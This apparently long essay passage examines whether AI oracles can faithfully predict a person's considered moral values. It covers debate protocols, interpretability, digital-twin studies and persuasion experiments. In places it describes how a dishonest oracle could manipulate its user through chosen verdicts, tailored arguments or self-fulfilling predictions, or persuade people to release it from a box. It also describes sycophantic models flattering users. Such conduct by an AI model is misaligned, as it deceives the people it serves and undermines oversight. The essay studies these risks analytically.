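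If Ana has fixed every detail of the town, the complete record of the simulation is something like a proof of the answer, since each step follows from the last by the rules of the program. But somebody would have to run the copies to produce the record, and checking it line by line would take about as long as running them. The record would also prove only that this program ends in yes. A proof about the program can't establish whether it is a faithful copy of Ana.

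AI debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges between them, is a way to shorten such a check. Suppose both AIs have run the thousand-year simulation and one is lying about the result. The judge asks each for the exact state of the town at the end of year 500. If they agree, their dispute concerns the later half, and if they don't, it concerns the earlier half. A thousand years contain about 365,000 days, so 19 halvings narrow the dispute to one day. Further halvings narrow it to a single step of the calculation, which a person can check.

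This requires debaters who know the state of the town in year 500, and oracles that only predict the verdict don't have that information. Debates in which nobody knows all the parts have a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that the honest debater can't find the flaw, even while knowing there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. A prover splits its claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover then has to pick a part and show that its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making the parts obscure. In a July 2026 version that corrects an error in the original theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues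 prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can split its claim into parts that it can solve and whose probabilities can change slightly without overturning the conclusion.

A forecast about the town may well fail this stability condition. If the verdict depends on getting every yearly step right, a tiny change in each step's probability greatly changes the whole forecast, and no prover could establish that probability exactly for a year that nobody has observed. The protocol would therefore reject the argument even if its conclusion were true. This would usefully protect Ana from an unsupported answer, but it would leave her question unanswered.

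The guarantees also assume that human judgment is correct on the small questions where a debate ends. One such question might be whether a copy who had studied for 300 years would find a certain argument convincing. The human judge can only say whether the argument convinces her now.

### Comparing oracles and looking inside them

If several oracles give the same answer, that seems to be evidence for it. How much evidence depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and each of five oracles has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent and all five say yes, the odds on yes are

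(0.7 / 0.3)^5 ≈ 69 to 1

If the oracles always err together, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for a single oracle. Ana could measure how often their errors coincide on forecasts for one year, but she couldn't infer from this how often they coincide for a thousand. There is good reason to expect shared errors, since every oracle has learned from people with ordinary lifespans. Comparing their answers would mainly catch faults peculiar to one oracle, such as those caused by a defective training run. Christiano considered a related scheme, in which two models that can't communicate have to give the same account. The truth might be the easiest account for them to agree on, but he thought the scheme was pretty unlikely to work. Two human simulators could also agree by giving whatever account their judge would believe.

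Ana could also ask for the oracle's reasons. If they depend on the copies being persuaded by a book that isn't in their library, she has found a mistake. But a model may produce reasons because they sound good, even if they played no part in its forecast. An honest forecaster may also have few reasons to offer. Christiano compares such cases to the intuition that somebody dislikes you, when the only evidence may be that similar intuitions have usually been right. An oracle has no such record of predicting deliberations that last a thousand years. If it presents an argument about the far future that Ana finds sound, she can accept the conclusion because of the argument, but she still won't know whether it would have persuaded her copies.

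The remaining option is to examine the oracle's internal workings. In 2020, Christiano knew of no concrete proposal for understanding a model well enough to tell honest answers from strategic ones, though he thought even a crude understanding might help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites later research that found, without labelled examples, patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. A tool like this might catch an oracle that answers yes when its internal activity indicates that the answer is no.

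But researchers have to test the tool on statements whose truth they know, and for those statements, what is true and what a careful person would believe are usually the same. The reporter in the vault already reads the predictor's internal calculations, and it still comes in two versions. Even a perfect tool would only show that A really estimates 90% and B 20%, so Ana would learn that both oracles are honest but still not know which to believe.

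### Honest prediction without a judge's approval

In their "Scientist AI" programme, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to build honesty into training by keeping facts separate from reports of what somebody claimed. A user can then ask whether the diamond is in the vault, and a guard's word that it is there counts only as evidence. This approach is aimed at the difference between the translator and the human simulator, and it looks like a better starting point than rewarding a model for answers that people approve of.

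Friedl and colleagues hold that their results also apply to systems like this, but they say so in only one sentence and don't analyze Bengio's design. The same difficulty might arise from the labels. Somebody has to decide which statements count as facts, and they will presumably choose ones that careful people have verified. For those statements, "true" and "what the labellers would accept" always match, so a predictor could learn either. The harm would depend on how often the labellers make mistakes that the predictor can anticipate.

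Suppose the programme succeeds completely, and Ana puts her question to a predictor that has learned the right distinction. It would weigh theories of how minds change over centuries, including the ones behind A and B, by how plausible they were at the start and how well they fit the facts. Those two fit equally well. If the predictor started with half its confidence in each, it would answer 55%, and it could add that the evidence supports both theories equally, though one implies 90% and the other 20%. That is more useful to Ana than either oracle's answer alone. But another predictor, equally honest and trained on the same facts, might start with 80% confidence in A's theory and answer 76%.

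## How well language models predict particular people (from 2024)

The closest thing today to an oracle about Ana would be a language model given a great deal of information about her. Since 2024, researchers have set up such models for thousands of real people and compared the models' answers with the people's own. These tests show how well a machine predicts people over periods short enough to check, but they can't settle what happens in year 1,000.

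Ana could ask the oracle to predict what she would say today about people in the far future, what she would say after a week of study, or what her copies would say after 1,000 years. Most of the research tests predictions of what people would say today. A few studies examine how people change their minds over minutes or days.

### A thousand interviewed people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life story and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's whole transcript and told it to answer as them.

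The participants and their simulations answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulations chose the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 27% of the time. But people don't always repeat their own answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues used this as their yardstick:

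normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

This is the source of the often-quoted 85% figure, which readers can easily mistake for the share of answers the simulations got right.

A model can score above 1 on this scale. Suppose Ana is torn over a question and has an 80% chance of saying yes each time she is asked. She would repeat her answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always said yes would match her 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18.

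The low end of the scale is more misleading. In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released that September. Simulations that had both the interview and the participant's other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time, and participants repeated themselves 79.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 0.92. However, someone who knew nothing about the participants and always gave the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, for a ratio of 0.75. It is more informative to ask how far the simulations got from the most common answer towards people's own consistency:

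(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, race and political views, were right 60.4% of the time, which gives about 0.05 on this measure. Detailed information about a person therefore helped a lot.

The interviews helped partly because people had already revealed many of the survey answers in them. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

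The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulations tended to choose whatever would earn the most. Ana is deciding how to give away her savings, so a model that predicts her opinions well might still misjudge what she would do.

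Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. They collected the data before founding it, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Twins made from 500 answers

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that answers as one particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic choices. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours on the surveys over about a month.

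The twins received most of a person's answers and predicted the rest, mainly responses to classic psychology experiments. The scoring gave partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. The twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when repeating their own answers. But random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of people's own score, so the twins' score was a little over halfway from random guessing to people's own consistency.

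Some of the twins' errors were large. About 45% of the participants said they would refuse a vaccine that carried a 5% chance of death and prevented a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, but only 4% of the twins did. Nearly 99% of the twins also gave the exact number of African countries in the United Nations, while real people's guesses vary widely.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 more studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Many of the studies were new, so the model was less likely to have been trained on their results. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each person's answers to all the earlier questions. The table compares these twins with simpler predictors. Accuracy again measures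 how close a prediction is to the person's own answer. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random guessing, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

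Giving a model hundreds of a person's other answers barely improved its accuracy over giving it only demographic facts, but it did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. For example, suppose Ana rates her sense of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and a similar neighbour rates theirs at 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model with their full records might predict 3 for Ana and 5 for the neighbour. Both sets of predictions are off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

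The twins weren't very good at predicting group averages either. Their averages missed the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were too rational and too favourable to technology, and they represented people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics better than others. They did worse on political topics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. Ana's question may be one of these, since it probably sounds more respectable to say that people in the far future count equally.

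The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. Their best-informed simulations matched the real person's answer 73% of the time, and matched the answer of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they simulated. A better model may explain part of the difference, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without getting better results overall. The questions probably matter too, since Park's simulations predicted answers to a standard attitude survey, partly from other answers to the same survey, while Peng's twins often faced unfamiliar situations. Ana's question is about an attitude, but one she is unsure of and may never have discussed.

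All these results concern what people say today. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original 85% measures performance on questionnaires and tasks, and that the study didn't follow participants over time or ask people who know them well to judge the simulations. Park and colleagues chose a two-week gap, which they consider short enough that few attitudes should change, so their test hardly measures changes of mind.

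### What a patient would have wanted

When a patient can no longer decide about treatment, the usual approach is substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on that decision. Ana's plan has the same two parts, and a machine could at most help with the first.

Most people leave no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that existing instructions often don't cover the situation that arises. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor to estimate what a particular patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* says researchers would build it by surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and seeing how their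 choices vary with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion.

Critics object that this threatens the patient's autonomy, because treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than what similar people tend to want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version meant to avoid this problem. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critical reply, describes it as a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own digital traces, such as social media posts.

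Whether this answers the objection depends on how much the personal data influences the prediction. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins given hundreds of personal answers differed by 0.13 from twins given only demographics and by 0.25 from the real people, on a scale from 0 to 1. A medical predictor like that would look personal but mostly give the statistical guess that critics object to. In the study by Park and colleagues, the best-informed simulations agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than they agreed with a demographic prediction. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own predictor before relying on it.

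The vaccine question suggests that a predictor might also accept risky treatment much more readily than real people do. It would then consent to too much on behalf of patients who couldn't object. Researchers could look for this bias by testing the predictor on healthy volunteers, or on patients who recover and can say what they would have wanted.

Another possible objection is that even a correct prediction isn't a choice the patient made. The same is true of a relative's guess, and Earp and colleagues point out that relatives often struggle to make that guess and to bear responsibility for it. This is a good argument for showing relatives a prediction, but a weaker one for basing the decision on the prediction alone. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues still defend the personalized approach in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

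A patient predictor is meant to predict what the person would say now, though about circumstances they may never have considered. If the prediction is too uncertain, doctors can fall back on what would be best for the patient. Ana can't do this, because what would be best is the very question she is asking the oracle.

### Which arguments change a person's mind

To predict Ana's view after a week of study, a model has to identify which arguments would change her mind. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. They showed eight language models one reply at a time, told them to play the poster, and asked whether the reply had changed their view.

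The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models tended to pick replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' answers matched each other considerably more closely than they matched people's, which suggests that the models share many of their errors. However, the models had no information about the posters beyond the posts themselves, and a model given much more information about Ana might do better.

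*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models predict changes in people's opinions. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments and gave their opinion again. The models predicted each person's new opinion from the same comments and the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

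The models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on the scale. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the average size of people's changes, which is the error a forecaster would make by assuming that nobody would move. Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction, but they predicted too many small changes, while real people more often kept their opinion or changed it by a larger amount. The models' rankings of how convincing a particular person would find each comment had almost no relationship to the person's own rankings.

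In a further test, the models had to guess each person's starting opinion from the other information. All six models' predictions then differed systematically from people's actual opinions after reading. This is a problem for the plan to reach a thousand years through a series of weekly predictions, because after the first week each prediction would start from an earlier prediction instead of something Ana had said. Pohl and colleagues warn of such "simulation drift", but their experiment had only one round, so they didn't measure how quickly it would build up.

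### A real panel and its simulation

In 2017, a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce this with six language models. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, chosen to match the panel's starting opinions, ages and sexes. They gave the models each citizen's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

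Before the simulated citizens received any information, their support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After they read summaries of both sides and discussed the issue for three rounds in groups of six, support ranged from 31% to 49%, so every model ended with a majority for halting. The models could correctly name the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, but they didn't reproduce it in the simulation. Changing the plant's name to a fictional one didn't help.

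Discussion also seemed to matter less than it had at first. When the simulated citizens argued without seeing what anyone else said, the final results differed from those of the group discussions by at most nine percentage points. In a separate test, each citizen read the same argument against its position with different labels or none. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own earlier statement. They were less likely to switch when it was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label.

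The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, since the real session included experts and moderators and lasted much longer. Five facts about a person also convey far less than a two-hour interview. But even a model that predicted the panel's 59% correctly might be wrong about many of the panel's members. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses three large deliberative events, found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting in the same direction. The nearly constant total in South Korea could therefore hide many individual changes of mind. Jang and colleagues couldn't check this because the organizers hadn't released individual answers from the later surveys.

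None of these experiments tests a prediction of what one person would think after a week of study. Pohl and colleagues compare individuals with their simulations after only three comments, and the Korean study covers a longer deliberation but only for the group as a whole.

### From today's answer to the copies' verdict

Models predict people's current answers best when given related things those people have said. An interview can reveal Ana's present opinions about the far future even if nobody asks her about it directly, but it contains no statements by anyone who has thought for centuries. Her opinions today are evidence about the copies' verdict only to the extent that they last. If they drift as in the earlier example, even a perfect prediction of her present answer might provide no information about that verdict.

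*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses a Dutch panel that repeatedly asks the same people about politics, religion and social values. With enough years of such data, researchers could give a model someone's early answers and test whether it predicts the later ones. This would be much better evidence about slow changes than a two-week retest, though it would cover only part of a lifetime.

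Running simulated copies with today's models could also make Ana's question look easier than it is. In another experiment by Jang and colleagues, groups of simulated Koreans debated seven policy questions. Some groups began with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly split. On six of the seven questions, the groups ended up close together. If Ana's copies did this, she might conclude that careful thought leads to the same answer wherever it starts. But on five of the seven questions, real Korean opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final opinions. The groups had moved towards the side that most simulated citizens chose before any debate, so their agreement probably reflected the model's leanings.

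## Manipulation through answers about a person's values (argued from 2012, measured in 2025 and 2026)

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that an oracle that understands its readers well might persuade them to release it from its box or to serve its goals in other ways. An oracle could do this through answers on any subject, but answers about a person's own values are especially well suited to it.

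If a dishonest oracle tells Ana that a share price will double, she can wait and see, and she loses at most what she invested. But no later event will expose a lie about what her copies would conclude, and she may take her own disagreement as a sign that she hasn't thought for long enough. An answer that convinces her that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today may also change how she gives, votes and chooses a job, and which questions she asks the oracle next.

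To predict Ana's conclusions, the oracle needs information about which arguments move her, and that information would also help it persuade her. In an online discussion of what to ask a very capable system that might not mean well, one participant advised people to reveal as little as possible about their psychology. Ana can't follow this advice, because the oracle can't answer her question with so little information about her.

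*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested how much such knowledge matters by varying whether an AI tailored its arguments to the user's circumstances, while keeping its recommendation and evidence the same. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, but there was no detectable change in their ratings of the AI, including how far they trusted it. Ana therefore shouldn't expect to notice tailored persuasion by asking herself whether the oracle seems more impressive than usual.

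### Choosing among verdicts Ana would accept

If Ana already finds several verdicts plausible, a dishonest oracle can manipulate her by choosing among them, without making her believe anything outlandish. We can measure this freedom in bits. A free choice among *N* options carries log₂ *N* bits, so a choice between two options carries one bit.

Suppose the oracle could give 1,048,576 different verdicts about people in the far future, with various weights, conditions and exceptions, and Ana would accept 1,024 of them. Then

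log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 and log₂ 1,024 = 10

Her judgment takes away 10 of the oracle's 20 bits, and it can use the other 10 for its own ends. If each verdict has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading her to give her savings to an organization the oracle favours, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acceptable verdict would do so is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64

The number of bits is only an upper limit on the oracle's influence. If each of the 1,024 possible verdicts would lead Ana to give to one of the same two charities, the oracle has at most one bit of control over where her money goes.

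An oracle could have this much freedom without making any false predictions. The details Ana left open already allow 1,024 different towns. If each would produce a slightly different verdict, the oracle could pick the town whose verdict suits it and predict that verdict correctly. To discover this, Ana would have to ask which town it had picked and what would have happened in the others.

A page of reasons gives the oracle much more to choose from. Suppose the page has 400 words and every tenth word has one equally natural alternative. The oracle then has 40 free choices, which allow 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, versions of the page. Most of them would affect Ana in almost the same way. But if even one in a billion would lead her to act in a way that serves the oracle's goal, the oracle has about 1,100 such versions to choose from.

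### Answers chosen for truth and answers chosen for their effects

The calculation assumes an oracle that selects answers by what they will make Ana do. Participants in another online discussion disagreed about whether every oracle does this once people act on its answers. One view was that an oracle whose answers people follow is as much an agent as any other system. A critic replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to bring about particular outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle is supposed to select its answers by a standard such as truth, whatever people do with them.

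Suppose Ana decides to fund long-term projects if the oracle says yes and local ones if it says no, then swaps the two. An oracle designed only to answer truthfully gives the same answer both times, but one trying to steer her toward long-term projects has to change its answer from yes to no.

The critic's distinction seems right to me, but it protects Ana only if only one answer is true. If several towns fit her description, something other than the truth has to determine which verdict she hears. The critic also set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where more than one answer can be accurate.

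Others in the discussion pointed out that people often use answers in very predictable ways. For example, someone might ask what code to put into a robot and then install whatever the oracle writes. The same people wondered whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world in some direction when people use it like this. Ana would be in a similar position if she promised in advance to live by the verdict.

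### Telling an honest moral argument from one built to mislead

If Ana can't check the verdict, she might instead judge the oracle's arguments, perhaps with the help of an AI she trusts. Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about how well such an assistant could protect someone. Wei Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk with Christiano, possibly for a very long time, until he adopts some moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The messages would look like ordinary conversation about ethics, and Wei Dai asked how Christiano's own AI would recognize the manipulation.

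Christiano answered that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If the attacker writes many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead him, an equally capable defender can also predict its effect, and could then block it or explain the error. Wei Dai replied that the error might be a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect, since nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

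Wei Dai also considered a filter that flags anything a person would be unlikely to say without outside interference. People change their minds in surprising ways, so such a filter would cast suspicion on people who had sincerely changed their views. Moral progress would then depend on which statements the filters rated as likely. Christiano preferred to examine the effects of each message rather than try to work out whether its sender was malicious.

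He described a simple case in which an AI tries to estimate *X*, the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, but can observe only the judgment they reach in real life. If the AI has all the attacker's information, the attacker can't predictably push its estimate of *X* in either direction. The AI can foresee that the attacker's message will shift the person's real judgment, so it treats that judgment as weaker evidence.

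An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how someone selected an argument. Ana's assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that her copies would say yes, which is odds of 3 to 2. It then reads a convincing argument for yes. An honest source would find such an argument with probability 0.8 if the copies would say yes, and 0.3 if they would say no. The odds become

(3/2) × (0.8/0.3) = 4

which is a probability of 80%. A manipulator who wants a yes, and is skilled enough to produce a convincing argument whatever the truth is, would do so with probability 1 in both cases. The odds then stay at 3 to 2. If the assistant thinks that an honest source and a manipulator are equally likely, it should end up at 67.5%. The argument is the same, word for word, in all three cases.

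Ana usually has to judge a moral argument, unlike a mathematical proof, partly by how convincing it seems, and a skilled manipulator can make it seem convincing.

Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined ideal deliberation and that attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. He also accepted that the defender sees only the message that arrives, while the attacker saw the alternatives. The defender may therefore be unable to tell whether someone picked an argument to push Christiano towards a conclusion or whether good reasoning leads there. He thought this problem would arise only if the right answer depended on things other people knew and he and his AI didn't, and that the defender would notice a suspicious pattern after several messages. But a dishonest oracle might need to send Ana only one message, and it may well know more than her assistant does.

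### Verdicts that please

An oracle can also mislead Ana without planning to, if its training rewards answers that people like. If an oracle flatters investors, they eventually lose money and stop approving of it, but nothing similar happens when it flatters people about their values.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. One of their tests used 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, on average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault.

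They then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI over eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to a model that didn't. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Another experiment, with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, found larger differences. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues compared the two models with each other, so part of the difference in how people saw their conflicts may come from the other model's criticism.

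Ana would probably notice the flattery if an oracle simply told her she was right about everything, but a verdict can please her in subtler ways. For example, she might like to hear that her copies became more generous than she is, especially if she doesn't have to give more money this year as a result.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Another Claude model classified the conversations. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who delegate moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. A moderate case would be a user who regularly asks the AI whether they are a good person, and a severe case could be a user who says they trust only its ethical guidance. Between one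 in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which the AI had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgments, but they did find people who acted on false beliefs the AI had confirmed or regretted sending messages it had written for them. They saw only single conversations, and their signs of distortion included regret or resentment, which someone whose values have really changed may not feel. Ana, for example, would probably thank the oracle if a false verdict persuaded her completely.

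In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Developers who train an oracle on such ratings may reward it for making Ana depend on its judgment, even if they and the users giving the ratings all want honest answers.

### Honest answers that make themselves true

Even an oracle that reports exactly what it believes can change what Ana concludes by telling her its prediction. Suppose she has a 50% chance of concluding yes after a year of study if the oracle tells her nothing. If it tells her at the start that she will conclude yes, the chance rises to 80%, and if it tells her she will conclude no, the chance falls to 20%, so either prediction has an 80% chance of coming true. An oracle that chose its prediction by coin toss for each of 100 people like Ana would be right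 about roughly 80 of them. Anyone who judged it by that record would think it understood people well, even though its predictions contained no information about them.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in experiments based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which someone's reward depends on what a predictor expected them to choose. In one study, 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI followed a fixed policy and never learned from their choices, but people came to behave differently depending on the policy, which changed how accurate the predictions were. The researchers conclude that a prediction that starts out arbitrary can bring about what it predicts, and that repeated use may make an AI seem more capable when it hasn't improved. However, the participants were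 choosing between rewards and may have adjusted to the predictions without changing their values.

Ana's reaction can't affect copies made before she read the answer, but it can affect the next verdict. Suppose she asks again every year, and each time the oracle uses a new scan. At first there is a 52% chance that a copy of her would say yes, so the oracle honestly reports that yes is more likely. Hearing this moves her a fifth of the way from her current position to certainty. After *n* answers, the chance that a new copy would say yes is

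1 − 0.48 × 0.8^*n*

which is about 84% after five answers and 95% after ten. If the chance had started at 48%, the oracle would have said no each time, and after ten answers the chance of a yes would have been about 5%. Every report was honest, but a difference of four percentage points grew to about 90.

The oracle might try to allow for this by revising each prediction until it remains true after Ana reads it. In an online debate, one participant argued that this process gives the oracle a preference for some futures over others, because it discards predictions that would make themselves false and keeps those that would make themselves true. A critic answered that choosing the most probable future isn't the same as choosing the most desirable one, and that only the second involves a goal. That is a fair point about the oracle's motives, but it is less reassuring for Ana, since the procedure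 may still pick her future for reasons unrelated to whether it is good.

Not every change of this kind is manipulation. A friend who predicts that you'll enjoy teaching may give you the confidence to try it, and you may be glad you did. But once Ana hears the answer, she can no longer find out what she would have thought without it.

### How persuasive current systems are

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how much influence an oracle's answers could have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

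The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human in the first two experiments was, and found none more persuasive than the AI.

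The advantage seems to come mainly from how much information the AI can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

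In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Ana's savings are much larger than £1, and people may be more careful with larger sums.

Moral advice can change people's judgments even when it contains little information. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after someone online offers $300. In their first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. The advice shifted their judgments by about the same amount whether they thought it came from ChatGPT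 or from a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had told the AI to give useless advice, such as suggesting that someone with lazy teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions. When the same AI later gave sensible-looking advice on a dilemma, it was as persuasive as the AI that had been helpful all along. In the third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough at the time.

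In these experiments, the AI argued for a policy, recommended an action, or told people that they had behaved well. None of them tested the claim "this is what you would conclude". People might find a verdict more persuasive when it is presented as their own future opinion, because it seems to come from someone who shares their concerns. They might also dislike being told what they will think and try to prove the AI wrong.

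Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone. They could find two models that disagree about what volunteers would think after a week of study, then randomly assign each volunteer to see one forecast, the other, or neither. If volunteers who saw a yes ended with a yes more often than those who saw a no, the difference would measure the effect of the forecast. Another group could see the same answers presented as forecasts of what most people would conclude, to test whether it matters that the forecast is about the volunteer personally.

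### Protecting the person who receives the answer

The simplest protection is to make the oracle choose from a short list, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth design. A yes or no leaves less room for manipulation because it carries one bit, while the page of reasons could carry 40. The result for AI systems held to human length and speed suggests that shorter answers also persuade less. Still, those systems were as persuasive as expert debaters when they wrote about 55 words per message over several exchanges. Landes and colleagues' third study also suggests that people may follow a verdict even when it comes with no reasons. A bare verdict can also overstate the oracle's confidence. In the example of the yearly scans, Ana heard "yes" when the oracle's estimate was only 52%. Adding "too close to call" to the list would have prevented the first step of that drift.

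Several oracles can protect her from a single dishonest one. Suppose she asks five and follows the majority, and one of them is dishonest. It decides the outcome only if the other four split evenly. When each of those four is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the others, the chance of an even split is

6/16 = 37.5%

On finely balanced questions, which are the ones Ana most wants help with, one dishonest oracle in five would often decide the answer. If she acts only when all five agree, the dishonest oracle can stop her from acting but can't steer her by itself. Neither rule helps much against flattery, because oracles trained on people's approval may all be biased in the same direction. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested came from seven developers. Agreement among honest oracles could also strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction, since Ana would find five matching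 forecasts harder to ignore than one.

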